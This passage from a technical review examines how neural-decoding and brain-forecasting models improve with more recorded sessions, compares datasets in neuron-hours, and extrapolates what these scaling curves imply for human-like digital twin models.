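On average, models trained on five well-chosen sessions outperformed those trained on the best random pool, which outperformed those trained on all 84 sessions. Nearly all of the advantage over random pools comes from three targets, and for the other two it is 0.3 percentage points or less. The order in which sessions are added also changes the shape of the performance curve. With the best sessions first, the top five provide 86% of the largest gain, so the rest of the curve looks flat. Adding the worst first produces a steeper curve from the same recordings.

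Selecting sessions by fine-tuning score could bias the comparison, because the best of 84 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Jiang avoids most of this bias by ranking sessions on validation trials and reporting results on separate test trials. Luck on the validation trials also can't easily explain why the worst-ranked sessions did worse than random ones. But the trials were divided randomly between the two sets, so both contain the same neurons recorded on the same day. The ranking may be less useful for a later recording of the same mouse.

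The ranked pools also had an advantage over the random pools, because 84 trial runs on the target session guided their selection. A fairer comparison would draw many random sets of five sessions and keep the one with the best validation score. If the ranked five still did better, the ranking itself would explain their advantage. Freezing the transformer may also exaggerate the differences between pools, because ordinary fine-tuning could partly correct a poorly matched transformer.

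Jiang interprets a high rank as a sign that a session resembles the target, and notes that the top of the ranking depends on the target. No session was in the top five for all five targets, and only three were in the top 23 for all of them. However, if the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.1 sessions would be in all five top-23 lists, and about 8 would be in all five top-53 lists, compared with the actual 43. So mostly the same sessions ranked near the bottom for every target. Some recordings may be poor training material, perhaps because they are noisy or contain few usable neurons, and ordinary quality checks might remove them more easily.

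Selecting sessions this way does not save computing time. Training the 84 single-session networks takes about 84 hours on one graphics processor, and ranking them takes another 28 hours for each target. Pretraining on all 84 sessions also takes about 84 hours.

The poor result with all 84 sessions is partly a failure of the method. Unhelpful recordings would teach little to a network that could recognise them, but they shouldn't make it worse. Jiang tuned the training settings on pools of one and ten sessions, and different settings might work better for 84.

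### Shuffled channels

NDT3 reads channels in patches of 32, and each position within a patch has its own input weights. To test how much this arrangement limits transfer, Ye and colleagues again fine-tuned NDT3 on one minute of a target session and other sessions from the same monkey, but changed the order of the channels in the target session alone, in three ways:

- They put all the channels in random order.
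- They shifted every channel by 16 places, or half a patch.
- They rearranged whole patches but left the order within each patch unchanged.

After either of the first two changes, the other sessions from the same monkey helped no more than sessions from a different monkey. A shift of half a patch was as harmful as a full shuffle. When only the patches moved, NDT3 recovered some of the benefit, with or without pretraining.

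This loss is due to the method, because the monkey, its neurons and its movements stayed the same. NDT3's weak transfer between monkeys is therefore poor evidence of how similar their brains are. Even if two monkeys had identical brains, their electrodes would be in different places, and NDT3 can't handle a shift of 16 channels in a single monkey.

SPINT, the decoder by Le and colleagues that infers each unit's identity from its activity, is unaffected by channel order. Comparing its performance after training on other sessions from the same monkey with its performance after training on sessions from a different monkey would show how much transfer is lost for reasons other than channel order. POYO's results suggest that a good deal would be lost. POYO is also unaffected by the order of its inputs, yet pretraining on 140 sessions raised its R² for random-target reaching in a new monkey by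 only about 0.04.

Some recordings avoid the problem because their inputs match across animals. Widefield calcium imaging films much of the cortex at low resolution, so each pixel shows the combined activity of many neurons. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026) aligns these films to a brain atlas, so each token covers the same piece of cortex in every mouse. Behavior decoding improved as the pretraining data grew from 5% to 100% of the pool, including on test sets without fine-tuning. The vectors learned for the same location were also similar across mice. These results fit the idea that matching inputs make pooling easier, but widefield signals differ from spikes in too many ways for a direct comparison.

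### Repetitive movements

In many motor experiments, a monkey makes the same few movements hundreds of times. A decoder can do well by recognising which of these movements the monkey is making, without learning how neural activity changes with direction in general. With more sessions of the same task, a decoder that only recognises the standard movements would still do as well as one that has learned the general relationship.

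Ye and colleagues fine-tuned NDT3 on data from a monkey that pushed in one of eight directions to move a cursor. They used three directions for training and tested the model on the other five. Without pretraining, its predictions for a new direction stayed close to the nearest direction it had trained on. The version with 350 million parameters and 2,000 hours of pretraining did slightly better on directions between the trained ones, but mostly made the same error on directions outside their range.

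A much simpler decoder did better. The researchers smoothed the spikes and used principal component analysis to reduce 96 channels to the 10 strongest shared patterns of activity. They then used linear discriminant analysis to find the two dimensions that best separated the three trained directions, and fitted a linear filter to those dimensions. The decoder's predictions were rough, but they pointed in roughly the right direction even for movements absent from its training data. In those two dimensions, the neural activity for the eight directions was arranged around a circle, like the directions themselves.

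The recordings therefore contained the information that NDT3 failed to use. In further tests with only two trained directions, a linear filter fitted directly to all the channels failed much as NDT3 did, so the simpler decoder did not succeed merely because it was linear. Reducing the activity to two dimensions seems to have made the difference. The researchers chose this reduction because they already knew that reaching activity has this structure, which they had hoped NDT3 would learn from pretraining.

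More varied movements might force a network to learn the general relationship, or a better training method might let it learn that relationship from the existing data. Ye and colleagues say their tests can't determine which is needed. In the published version of the study, they judge that enlarging transformers of this type is unlikely to solve the problem of changing inputs or of repetitive behavior.

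### Neurons that are hard to predict

A network trained to reconstruct hidden activity has to predict every neuron, including those whose activity depends mostly on cells outside the recording. Errors on these neurons could dominate the loss, so that the network learns little from the others. Bae, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining*, tried to solve this by training on the more predictable neurons first.

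The researchers used calcium imaging from the Allen Brain Observatory, which covers 13 genetically modified mouse lines, each with fluorescent protein in particular types of neuron. For each line, they calculated the average skewness and kurtosis of the fluorescence. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate it. Both are high when a neuron is quiet most of the time and occasionally produces a large burst. Four lines had low values on both measures. Three of them label inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, and the fourth labels excitatory neurons that send signals from the cortex to the thalamus. The average kurtosis was 7 in these four lines and 149 in the other nine.

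Their model, POYO-CAP, modifies POYO+. During pretraining on the four selected lines, it receives the first half of a window and predicts its own internal representation of the second half. It also learns to identify the orientation of moving stripes, which keeps the representations from all becoming the same and carrying no information. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the other nine lines to identify stripes or reconstruct the film the mouse was watching.

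POYO-CAP did 12% to 13% better than the same architecture trained from scratch, and its performance rose smoothly as the network grew. Larger networks pretrained on a mixture of all the neuron types stopped improving or became unstable. This suggests that the pretraining method was the problem, because the mixed recordings became more useful once the network had learned from the regular ones.

However, this result concerns the size of the network and is weaker evidence about the effect of adding sessions. It also doesn't reflect the usual case, in which a model is pretrained on a large pool and fine-tuned on a small target dataset. Here the pretraining set had 134 sessions and about 80,000 samples, while the fine-tuning set had 299 sessions and almost 1.2 million samples. And because Bae and colleagues selected whole mouse lines, their two groups differ in cell type and in the animals, as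 well as in the statistics of the activity. They fixed the dividing line between the groups in advance and did not test others. Selecting individual neurons by kurtosis within the same mice would show whether regular activity is what matters.

Pooling sessions can help even when they contain different types of neurons. Azabou and colleagues trained POYO+ on the entire Allen collection, with all cell types together. POYO+ learns only to decode stimuli and behavior, so it can give little weight to a neuron whose activity is unpredictable. A network trained to reconstruct activity still has to predict that neuron's activity.

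### Unrecorded neurons

Even the largest recordings used to train OmniMouse cover only about 11,000 of the tens of millions of neurons in a mouse's brain. Activity that depends on the rest is effectively noise for a model, and more sessions with equally sparse coverage can't remove that noise. If this is the main obstacle, models should improve faster with added sessions in small animals, where microscopes can record much of the brain at once.

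*POCO* tests its forecasts on a collection that includes several such recordings. The next table gives approximate averages, with durations calculated from the number of frames and the frame rate.

| Animal | Laboratory | Sessions | Neurons per session | Minutes per session | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | Deisseroth | 19 | 11,000 | 65 | 21 |
| Larval zebrafish | Ahrens | 15 | 77,000 | 31 | 8 |
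| Mouse | Harvey | 12 | 1,600 | 46 | 9 |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Zimmer | 5 | 126 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Flavell | 40 | 136 | 16 | 10 |

A larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons, and the Ahrens recordings cover most of its brain. The worm recordings include a little under half of the animal's 302 neurons. But the recordings are short, and the fish and worms were imaged at only one to three frames a second, which is too slow to follow individual spikes. *ZAPBench* (2025) is another public test of whole-brain forecasting in zebrafish, but it uses a single fish, so it can't show the effect of adding animals.

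The worm has the steepest reported curve. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained several types of network on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next time step. With the best type, a recurrent network, each doubling of the training data divided the error by about 1.57, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.65. At that rate, halving the error takes about three times as much data, compared with the more than 300 times as much it would take for iBrain's maze decoding.

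The worm experiments also differed in other ways, so this difference can't be attributed to the missing neurons. The worm networks were trained on the first half of each recording and tested on the second half, so additional training data could come from the test animals. Predicting the next frame of a slow calcium signal is also much easier than decoding a movement or forecasting a whole second of activity. The trend can't continue for long, because ten more doublings would divide the error by about 90, and some of the error is surely measurement noise.

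Worms have another advantage, because each of their 302 neurons has a name and a counterpart in every other worm. Steep improvement with added sessions could therefore come from inputs that match across worms as easily as from nearly complete recordings. Zebrafish data could separate these explanations, because the recordings cover most of the brain but the neurons do not match one for one across fish.

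Unrecorded neurons can also make a curve look shallow by adding error that more data cannot remove. Suppose ten times as much data halves the removable error, from 0.10 to 0.05. If the remaining noise adds 0.10, the total error falls from 0.20 to 0.15, a reduction of 25%. If unrecorded neurons raise that noise to 0.60, the total falls from 0.70 to 0.65, a reduction of only 7%. The exponent for the removable error is the same in both cases.

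Whole-brain zebrafish recordings could be used to test directly whether missing neurons limit the benefit of more sessions. Researchers could train a network to predict the same target neurons from 1%, 10% or all of the other neurons, and vary the number of fish in training. If adding fish improved predictions faster when the network had more neurons as inputs, after allowing for the different noise floors, that would be good evidence that missing neurons limit the benefit.

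### Separating the data from the method

A flat curve for one network doesn't show that the data are exhausted, because the network's size may be the limit. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss of a network with N parameters approaches E + A/N^α as the data increase, where E is the floor for networks of any size. If E is 1.00 and A/N^α is 0.10, the curve levels off at 1.10, which could be mistaken for the floor. A larger network, for which A/N^α is 0.02, would level off at 1.02.

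More data can appear not to help when the network is too small. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) found this with measurements of gene activity in individual cells. When it varied the amount of data and the size of the network together, the pretraining loss followed a regular scaling law. It also notes that the pretraining loss can keep falling while performance on practical tasks barely improves, if the data are not varied enough for those tasks. Experiments on neural recordings also need to vary data and network size together, with training settings tuned for each size. OmniMouse comes closest to this, and its largest network brought little further gain.

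The training objective may also limit how much additional recordings help. Ye and colleagues pretrained 45-million-parameter versions of NDT3 on up to 200 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned them to decode a monkey's attempts to control an unstable cursor. When pretraining used neural activity alone, decoding stopped improving after 25 hours, although predictions of the activity itself continued to improve. When the networks also learned to predict behavior during pretraining, decoding kept improving up to 200 hours. The plateau with neural activity alone therefore didn't show that further recordings were useless for decoding. The behavioral measurements also added information, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective.

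Most of these networks also can't be tested on a new session until researchers have fitted new weights to it. Jiang's stitching layers have about 1.2 million weights per session, and the pretraining sessions average about 400 three-second trials, or 20 minutes of data. A poor score may therefore reflect badly fitted stitching layers even if the shared transformer has learned something useful. Jiang recommends developing models that work on new sessions without fitting, as a language model does on new text.

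The effects of new neurons and a new brain are the hardest to separate, because a new animal brings both. Researchers could separate them by randomly dividing the neurons recorded in each mouse into two groups and pretraining a network on one group. They would then adapt the network to the other group and, separately, to neurons from new mice, using new trials and equal amounts of target data. The target neurons would be new to the network in both tests. If it did equally badly on both, the main problem would be its handling of unfamiliar neurons, and a better method might solve that with existing recordings. If it adapted well to the other neurons in the same mice but poorly to those in new mice, differences between the animals would more likely be the cause.

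## What the curves imply for human-like models

No existing method can record every neuron in a living person's brain. Mineault and colleagues therefore discuss a coarser goal, the embodied digital twin, which would be trained on a person's neural activity, behavior and body measurements without copying the brain's wiring. Existing scaling curves could be extended to estimate how many recordings this would take, but they measure narrower abilities, and small choices about how to extend them can change the estimate by a factor of thousands.

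### Building a twin

Mineault and colleagues describe a twin as a patchwork of parts:

1. A model of the senses, such as a digital twin of the visual cortex, estimates how the brain would respond to what the simulated person sees.
2. A second network learns to predict the next state of the brain and body from earlier states, much as a language model predicts the next token.
3. A simulated body in a virtual environment carries out the network's commands. Each movement changes what the senses receive, a loop that is missing from a model of neural activity alone.
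4. Further training in the virtual environment covers situations that the recordings do not.

Some of these parts already exist for animals. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body by imitating real rats. Activity inside the network came to resemble activity in the circuits that control movement in the rats' brains. This is encouraging for the project, but if imitating movement already produces some of the resemblance, it is unclear how much neural recordings would add.

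That question matters for the safety argument, which rests on the hope that a twin would share human motives and that people could understand it as they understand one another. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that it might also inherit aggression and a desire for power, and that the benefit depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate, including that brain data narrows down the possible models more than behavior alone does. The last step in the list adds another difficulty, because training the twin with rewards in a virtual world would give it some habits that don't come from the person.

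### Three different targets

A human-like model could be one that predicts neural activity, reproduces behavior in a known task, or acts like a human in new situations. Existing curves, such as those for OmniMouse's forecasting score, directly measure how well a model predicts neural activity.

The curves for motor cortex measure the second ability only in part. A decoder such as NDT3 or iBrain receives spikes from a brain that is already planning and producing a movement, and translates them into hand velocity. A twin would itself have to choose the movement. A decoder with a perfect score might therefore be useless as a model of how a monkey decides where to reach.

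As models grow, their match to behavior can also keep improving while their match to neural activity levels off. Willeke and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gokce and Schrimpf that found this pattern in vision models. A curve for one measure is therefore a poor substitute for a curve for the other.

None of the scaling studies measures the third ability, and the usual scores could rank a model higher even if it behaves less like the animal. Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left or right equally often. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the wall and which the mouse never takes. A model that picked left or right at random would behave more like the mouse but have a larger expected error.

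Mineault and colleagues compare simulating a brain to modeling weather and climate. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day a year from now, but a good model can still produce the right mix of warm and cold days. Likewise, tiny errors in even a very good brain simulation may grow until its activity no longer matches the real brain's. They suggest comparing the whole range of simulated and real behavior over long periods.

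One such test is the embodied Turing test, which Zador and colleagues proposed for virtual animals. A judge watches a real animal and a simulated one in a virtual environment and tries to tell them apart. A virtual beaver has to behave as beavers typically do, including in environments absent from its training, but it doesn't have to reproduce what a particular beaver did. Mineault and colleagues would add tests of learning, such as whether practice at one task helps or harms performance at another. A scaling curve for human-like behavior would need scores from tests like these on its vertical axis.

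The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* explains why success on familiar data may not carry over to new situations. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

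Neural recordings contain more information than a diary, but many different models might still fit a person's activity during a hundred hours of reading and conversation, yet predict different behavior in a fire. Recordings of other people could improve a digital twin's predictions of how humans usually react, but they couldn't supply one person's memories. A twin of a particular individual would therefore need more data from that individual than a generic human-like model would.

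### The datasets in neuron-hours

To compare the amounts of data behind the curves, we need a common unit, here neuron-hours. The total of about 5 million neuron-hours for OmniMouse assumed 8 samples a second, but the rates ranged from 6 to 14. A neuron-hour has 6 × 3,600 = 21,600 samples at the lowest rate and 50,400 at the highest, so the dataset's 150 billion samples amount to between 3.0 million and 6.9 million neuron-hours.

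The next table gives similar conversions for other datasets. NDT3's "neurons" are electrode channels. The figure for iBrain's spikes is the least certain. Those spikes come from the Neural Pile, a collection of 476 billion tokens according to its title. The conversion assumes that Chen and colleagues trained on the whole collection and that each token is one unit's spike count in a 20-millisecond bin, the bin size they used.

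| Data | Calculation | Neuron-hours |
|---|---|---|
| POYO, 100 sessions | Published total | 4,367 |
| NEDS, 74 sessions | 27,380 neurons × about 11 minutes | 5,000 |
| NDT3 | 1,750 hours × about 100 channels | 175,000 |
| *BrainWideBench* | 611,000 units × about 1.33 hours | 810,000 |
| iBrain, spikes only | 476 billion counts × 0.02 seconds ÷ 3,600 | 2.6 million |
| OmniMouse | 150 billion samples ÷ 6 to 14 a second ÷ 3,600 | 3.0 to 6.9 million |

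OmniMouse's dataset is thus about as large as all public recordings of single neurons in animals combined as of 2024. Mineault and colleagues estimated those at 3.3 million neuron-hours, with more than 94% in the ten largest datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice. They also found about 100,000 hours of open neural data of all kinds, of which the largest share is human intracranial EEG.

Neuron-hours can overstate how useful a dataset is. The 15 zebrafish recordings from the Ahrens laboratory last only 8 hours in total, but with about 77,000 neurons each they provide some 600,000 neuron-hours, more than three times as many as NDT3's 1,750 hours of recordings. Yet slow images of larval fish are unlikely to be three times as useful for decoding a person's attempted movements. Neuron-hours also don't account for how varied the behavior was or how many individuals took part.

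A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so recording all of them for one hour would supply about 86 billion neuron-hours, between 12,000 and 29,000 times as much as the OmniMouse dataset. A twin might not need recordings of every neuron, because neurons partly duplicate one another. Mineault and colleagues estimated that researchers can reliably measure about 30 independent patterns of activity in the worm *C. elegans* and hundreds in larval zebrafish. For the mouse brain, they extrapolated to between 10,000 and 1 million.

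These numbers are far smaller than the numbers of neurons, but they are uncertain. The count of patterns grew as a power of the number of recorded neurons, with exponents from 0.5 to 0.91, so recording ten times as many neurons revealed three to eight times as many patterns. The count also depends on what the animals were doing. A mouse doing something harder than running on a wheel may use patterns that never appeared in these recordings.

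### Extending iBrain's curve

The simplest extrapolation draws a straight line through two points, with hours on a logarithmic axis. iBrain is a convenient example because it has the largest range of pretraining hours for motor decoding. As pretraining increased from 500 to 7,160 hours, its R² rose from 0.882 to 0.914 for maze reaching and from 0.887 to 0.903 for the bump task. Chen and colleagues did not extrapolate these results. The calculations below are only arithmetic on their published endpoints, with a target of R² = 0.95.

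For the maze, each tenfold increase in hours adds

g = (0.914 − 0.882) / log₁₀(7,160 / 500) = 0.032 / 1.156 = 0.0277

Closing the remaining gap of 0.95 − 0.914 = 0.036 takes 1.30 tenfold increases, which brings the total to 7,160 × 10^1.30, or about 140,000 hours. For the bump task, the gain per tenfold increase, g, is only 0.0138, so closing the gap of 0.047 takes 3.40 tenfold increases, or about 18 million hours.

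The first figure equals 16 years of nonstop recording from one animal and exceeds the total hours of open neural data that Mineault and colleagues found. The second equals about 2,000 years. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 100 only because the test changed, since the model and pretraining data are the same. The published scores have three decimals, and rounding alone could put the bump estimate anywhere from about 10 million to 33 million hours.

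A straight line can't be right forever, since the one for the maze would pass the impossible value of R² = 1 at about 9 million hours. A more realistic curve approaches a ceiling C:

C − R² = A × hours^(−β)

Here C is the noise ceiling, which nobody knows for these tests. For any assumed ceiling, the two endpoints determine A and β, which gives the middle rows of the next table.

| Assumption | Hours for the maze | Hours for the bumps |
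|---|---|---|
| Straight line, R² = 0.95 | 140,000 | 18 million |
| Ceiling of 1.00, R² = 0.95 | 690,000 | 750 million |
| Ceiling of 0.96, R² = 0.95 | 16 million | 970 billion |
| Ceiling of 0.94, R² = 0.95 | Never | Never |
| Straight line, correlation = 0.95 | 2,750 | 6,600 |

All these curves pass through the same two points, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The straight line probably overestimates future gains, because iBrain's gains shrank beyond 2,000 hours.

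Only the score changes in the last row. If a decoder's predictions are neither systematically too large nor too small, R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual movement. An R² of 0.9025 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, and iBrain has already passed that level on both tests. A model said to need 20 times more data to reach 95% on R² could therefore already be at 95% on correlation.

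The time needed to collect the data is as uncertain as the amount needed. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging. They expect that, if these trends continue, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common in 2035 and imaging will reach 10 million. But recording more neurons per session might not help as much as recording for more hours, and iBrain's curve measures the amount of data only in hours. Laboratories could also collect more hours without new technology by running more experiments in parallel.

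Even a reliable estimate for R² = 0.95 would apply only to decoding a monkey's movements. It could not be converted into an estimate for human-like behavior, because no study has measured how decoding accuracy relates to such behavior.

### How well EEG extrapolations hold up

Scaling studies with EEG, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, give some idea of how far such curves can be trusted. EEG is cheap and harmless, so researchers can record thousands of people. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks on four datasets, one for recognising imagined movements, one for identifying sleep stages and two for detecting abnormal recordings. The networks were tested only on people who were not in the training data.

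The researchers fitted a curve with separate terms for the number of subjects and the amount of recording from each, using results from at most half of the available subjects. They then used the curve to predict the loss with 75% and 100% of the subjects. The typical error was below 0.1 in 17 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. Power laws can therefore forecast the effect of doubling a human dataset fairly well. But the extrapolations from iBrain's results go 20 to 2,500 times beyond the data, even with the straight line.

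The fitted parameters show why longer forecasts are risky. In 11 of the 20 combinations, the estimated floor of the loss was zero, which would mean perfect classification with unlimited data. This is implausible for noisy scalp recordings labeled by people. The exponents also varied widely. For the network EEGNeX, the exponent for subjects was 1.99 on one dataset of abnormal recordings and 0.17 on the other. Halving the part of the loss that depends on the number of subjects would take 1.4 times as many people on the first dataset and 59 times as many on the second.

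Mauricio and colleagues also compared recruiting more people with recording each person for longer. When the total amount of data was the same, choosing one over the other usually made little difference to one network's accuracy. They recommend prioritising more people because the benefit of longer recordings soon levelled off. About two minutes of imagined movement per person was enough in one dataset, and a single night per person was enough in the sleep dataset.

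In motor cortex, by contrast, more data from the target individual helped much more than data from others. EEG electrodes sit at roughly standard positions on every head, so the inputs match across people far better than individual neurons do. The EEG tasks are also much simpler. A few minutes of recording per person may be enough to recognise a common sign of disease, but a model of someone's personality would need details that other people's recordings don't contain.

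### Adding brain data to other AI models

A human-like model could start as an ordinary AI model, trained on text, images or examples of a task, and then be trained further on brain data to become more like a person. This could take much less neural data than learning everything from recordings.

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, derived how many task examples a brain sample could replace. In their theory, the brain responds to some features of an input, such as a picture, and ignores the rest. A model first learns these features from neural recordings. It then learns the task from labelled examples, with a penalty for relying on features outside the ones it found in the brain. If it has n_B brain samples and n_T task examples, the exchange rate ρ satisfies

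error(n_B, n_T) = error(0, n_T + ρ n_B)

An exchange rate of 3 means that the brain samples lower the error as much as three times their number of extra task examples would. When there are many task examples, the rate is approximately

ρ = [(d − k) / d] × σ² / [n_B m² / (d − k) + δ]

- d is the number of input dimensions, such as pixels, and k is the number of features that the recorded brain activity reflects.
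- σ² is the variance of the noise in the task labels.
- m measures misalignment, the part of the task that depends on features missing from the recordings.
- δ depends on noise and alignment, and it is large when the brain's features are hard to learn.

Each new brain sample is worth fewer task examples than the last, and the total value of the brain data can't exceed σ²(d − k)² / (d m²) task examples. With 4,096 pixels, 410 features, m = 0.05 and a noise variance of 1, the limit is about 1.3 million examples. Doubling m reduces it to about 330,000. For a model that already has 1.3 million task examples, brain data could reduce the number of task examples needed by at most about half. For a model with 130 million, the reduction would be at most about 1%.

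Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data is most useful in small to moderate amounts, for tasks with few or noisy labels. Much of its value comes from showing which parts of the input the brain ignores. In one of their simulated examples, it was best to collect no brain data once a brain sample cost 20 times as much as a task label.

Their theory is linear, and they chose settings favourable to brain data, so the numbers are not forecasts for real networks. The formula does suggest why imitating a person might differ from other tasks. If the task is to do what a certain person would do, everything that determines the answer passes through that person's brain. Complete recordings could therefore bring m close to zero and remove the limit, but electrodes in a few square millimetres of cortex would miss most of the relevant features, so m could be large.

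Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, fitted readouts from more than 600 vision models trained on images to predict brain responses in eight datasets. These included electrode recordings from macaques, as well as human EEG, functional MRI (which tracks blood oxygen) and MEG (which measures the brain's magnetic fields). Larger models and those trained on more images predicted brain activity better, but the improvement levelled off in every kind of recording. Beyond that point, making a model better at recognising objects did little to make it more like a brain.

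Training the vision models on neural data as well made their responses slightly more like the brain's. For one small transformer, the average noise-corrected correlation with brain responses rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains usually carried over to other datasets, even from one type of recording to another. This is some evidence that the model learned something about brains in general and not only about one laboratory's equipment.

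Using more neural data to fit the readouts helped most, and scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. This resembles the quick learning of the readouts in the mouse models. Gokce and colleagues fitted a ceiling to each curve. For four datasets it was a perfect score of 1, although current scores were between about 0.25 and 0.46. As with the zero floors in the EEG study, a curve can fit the measured range well but provide little evidence of where the improvement will end.

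### The disagreement about scale

Willeke and colleagues are among the optimists, and they hope that new abilities will emerge suddenly. But they also write that there is no consensus on whether the usual scaling laws apply to recordings of single neurons.

*Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, an essay in The Transmitter, makes a broader argument for scale. The "bitter lesson" is the AI researcher Rich Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods which keep improving with more computation tend to beat clever solutions built for one problem. The essay argues that neural data is unlikely to be an exception. Brain activity depends on too many interacting variables for any experiment to control, so models fitted to one narrow experiment rarely work in another. Large models trained on many species, brain regions and tasks might do better. The essay cites protein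 folding, where AI succeeded after traditional models had made little progress.

OmniMouse's results complicate this argument. Sutton's lesson concerns methods that improve with more computation, but enlarging OmniMouse beyond 80 million parameters barely improved its performance on the neural tasks. Computation can replace human cleverness only where there is enough data to learn from. The essay's proposals partly reflect this, since they also include shared archives and recordings of animals and people in natural settings. Such recordings might help more than further hours of the same experiments. Most of the benefits the essay lists, such as better brain-computer interfaces and mental-health monitoring, don't require a model that acts like a person.

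Sceptics of scaling include Jiang and colleagues, who blame its limits on differences between sessions, and Ye and colleagues, who blame changing inputs and repetitive behaviour. Jiang and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for reporting gains from pretraining without measuring in detail how those gains change with the amount of data. Ye and colleagues write in their poster *Neural Data Transformer 3* that more scaling may still improve performance on some tasks but will require larger models.

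The two sides disagree less than it seems. The sceptics' evidence comes from training models that handle new neurons poorly on more of the kinds of recordings that laboratories already make. The optimists mostly ask for richer recordings and better models. Neither side has tested whether a model would improve faster if trained on single-neuron recordings made during varied, natural human behavior, because no such dataset exists.

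None of these works estimates how many hours or neuron-hours of recording a human-like model would need. The closest figure is the 2 to 3 hours per neuron that Mineault and colleagues tentatively suggest for animal visual areas. Multiplying this by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives 170 to 260 billion neuron-hours, but this means little as an estimate for a human-like model because it assumes that every neuron needs its own recording, that the rest of the human brain is as easy to model as an animal's visual cortex, and that predicting neural activity is enough to reproduce a person.

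*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of a longer report, calls more and better experimental data the main thing that brain models lack, ahead of hardware and algorithms. But it lists how much models improve with a given amount and quality of data among the "critical unknowns." The longer report adds that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely. If two models predict the same activity but differ in their internal causes, more hours of passive recording may not distinguish them. Stimulating or silencing particular neurons could, because the models would then predict different responses.

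The summary proposes answering the question in animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and small fish, before trying mammals. Fully emulating one such brain would probably cost a few hundred million dollars or less. Researchers could record much of the brain in these animals, vary the amount of data, and test the resulting models in simulated bodies and unfamiliar environments. This would produce the first curves relating the amount of neural data to how much a model behaves like the animal, though a curve for flies would still have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to people.
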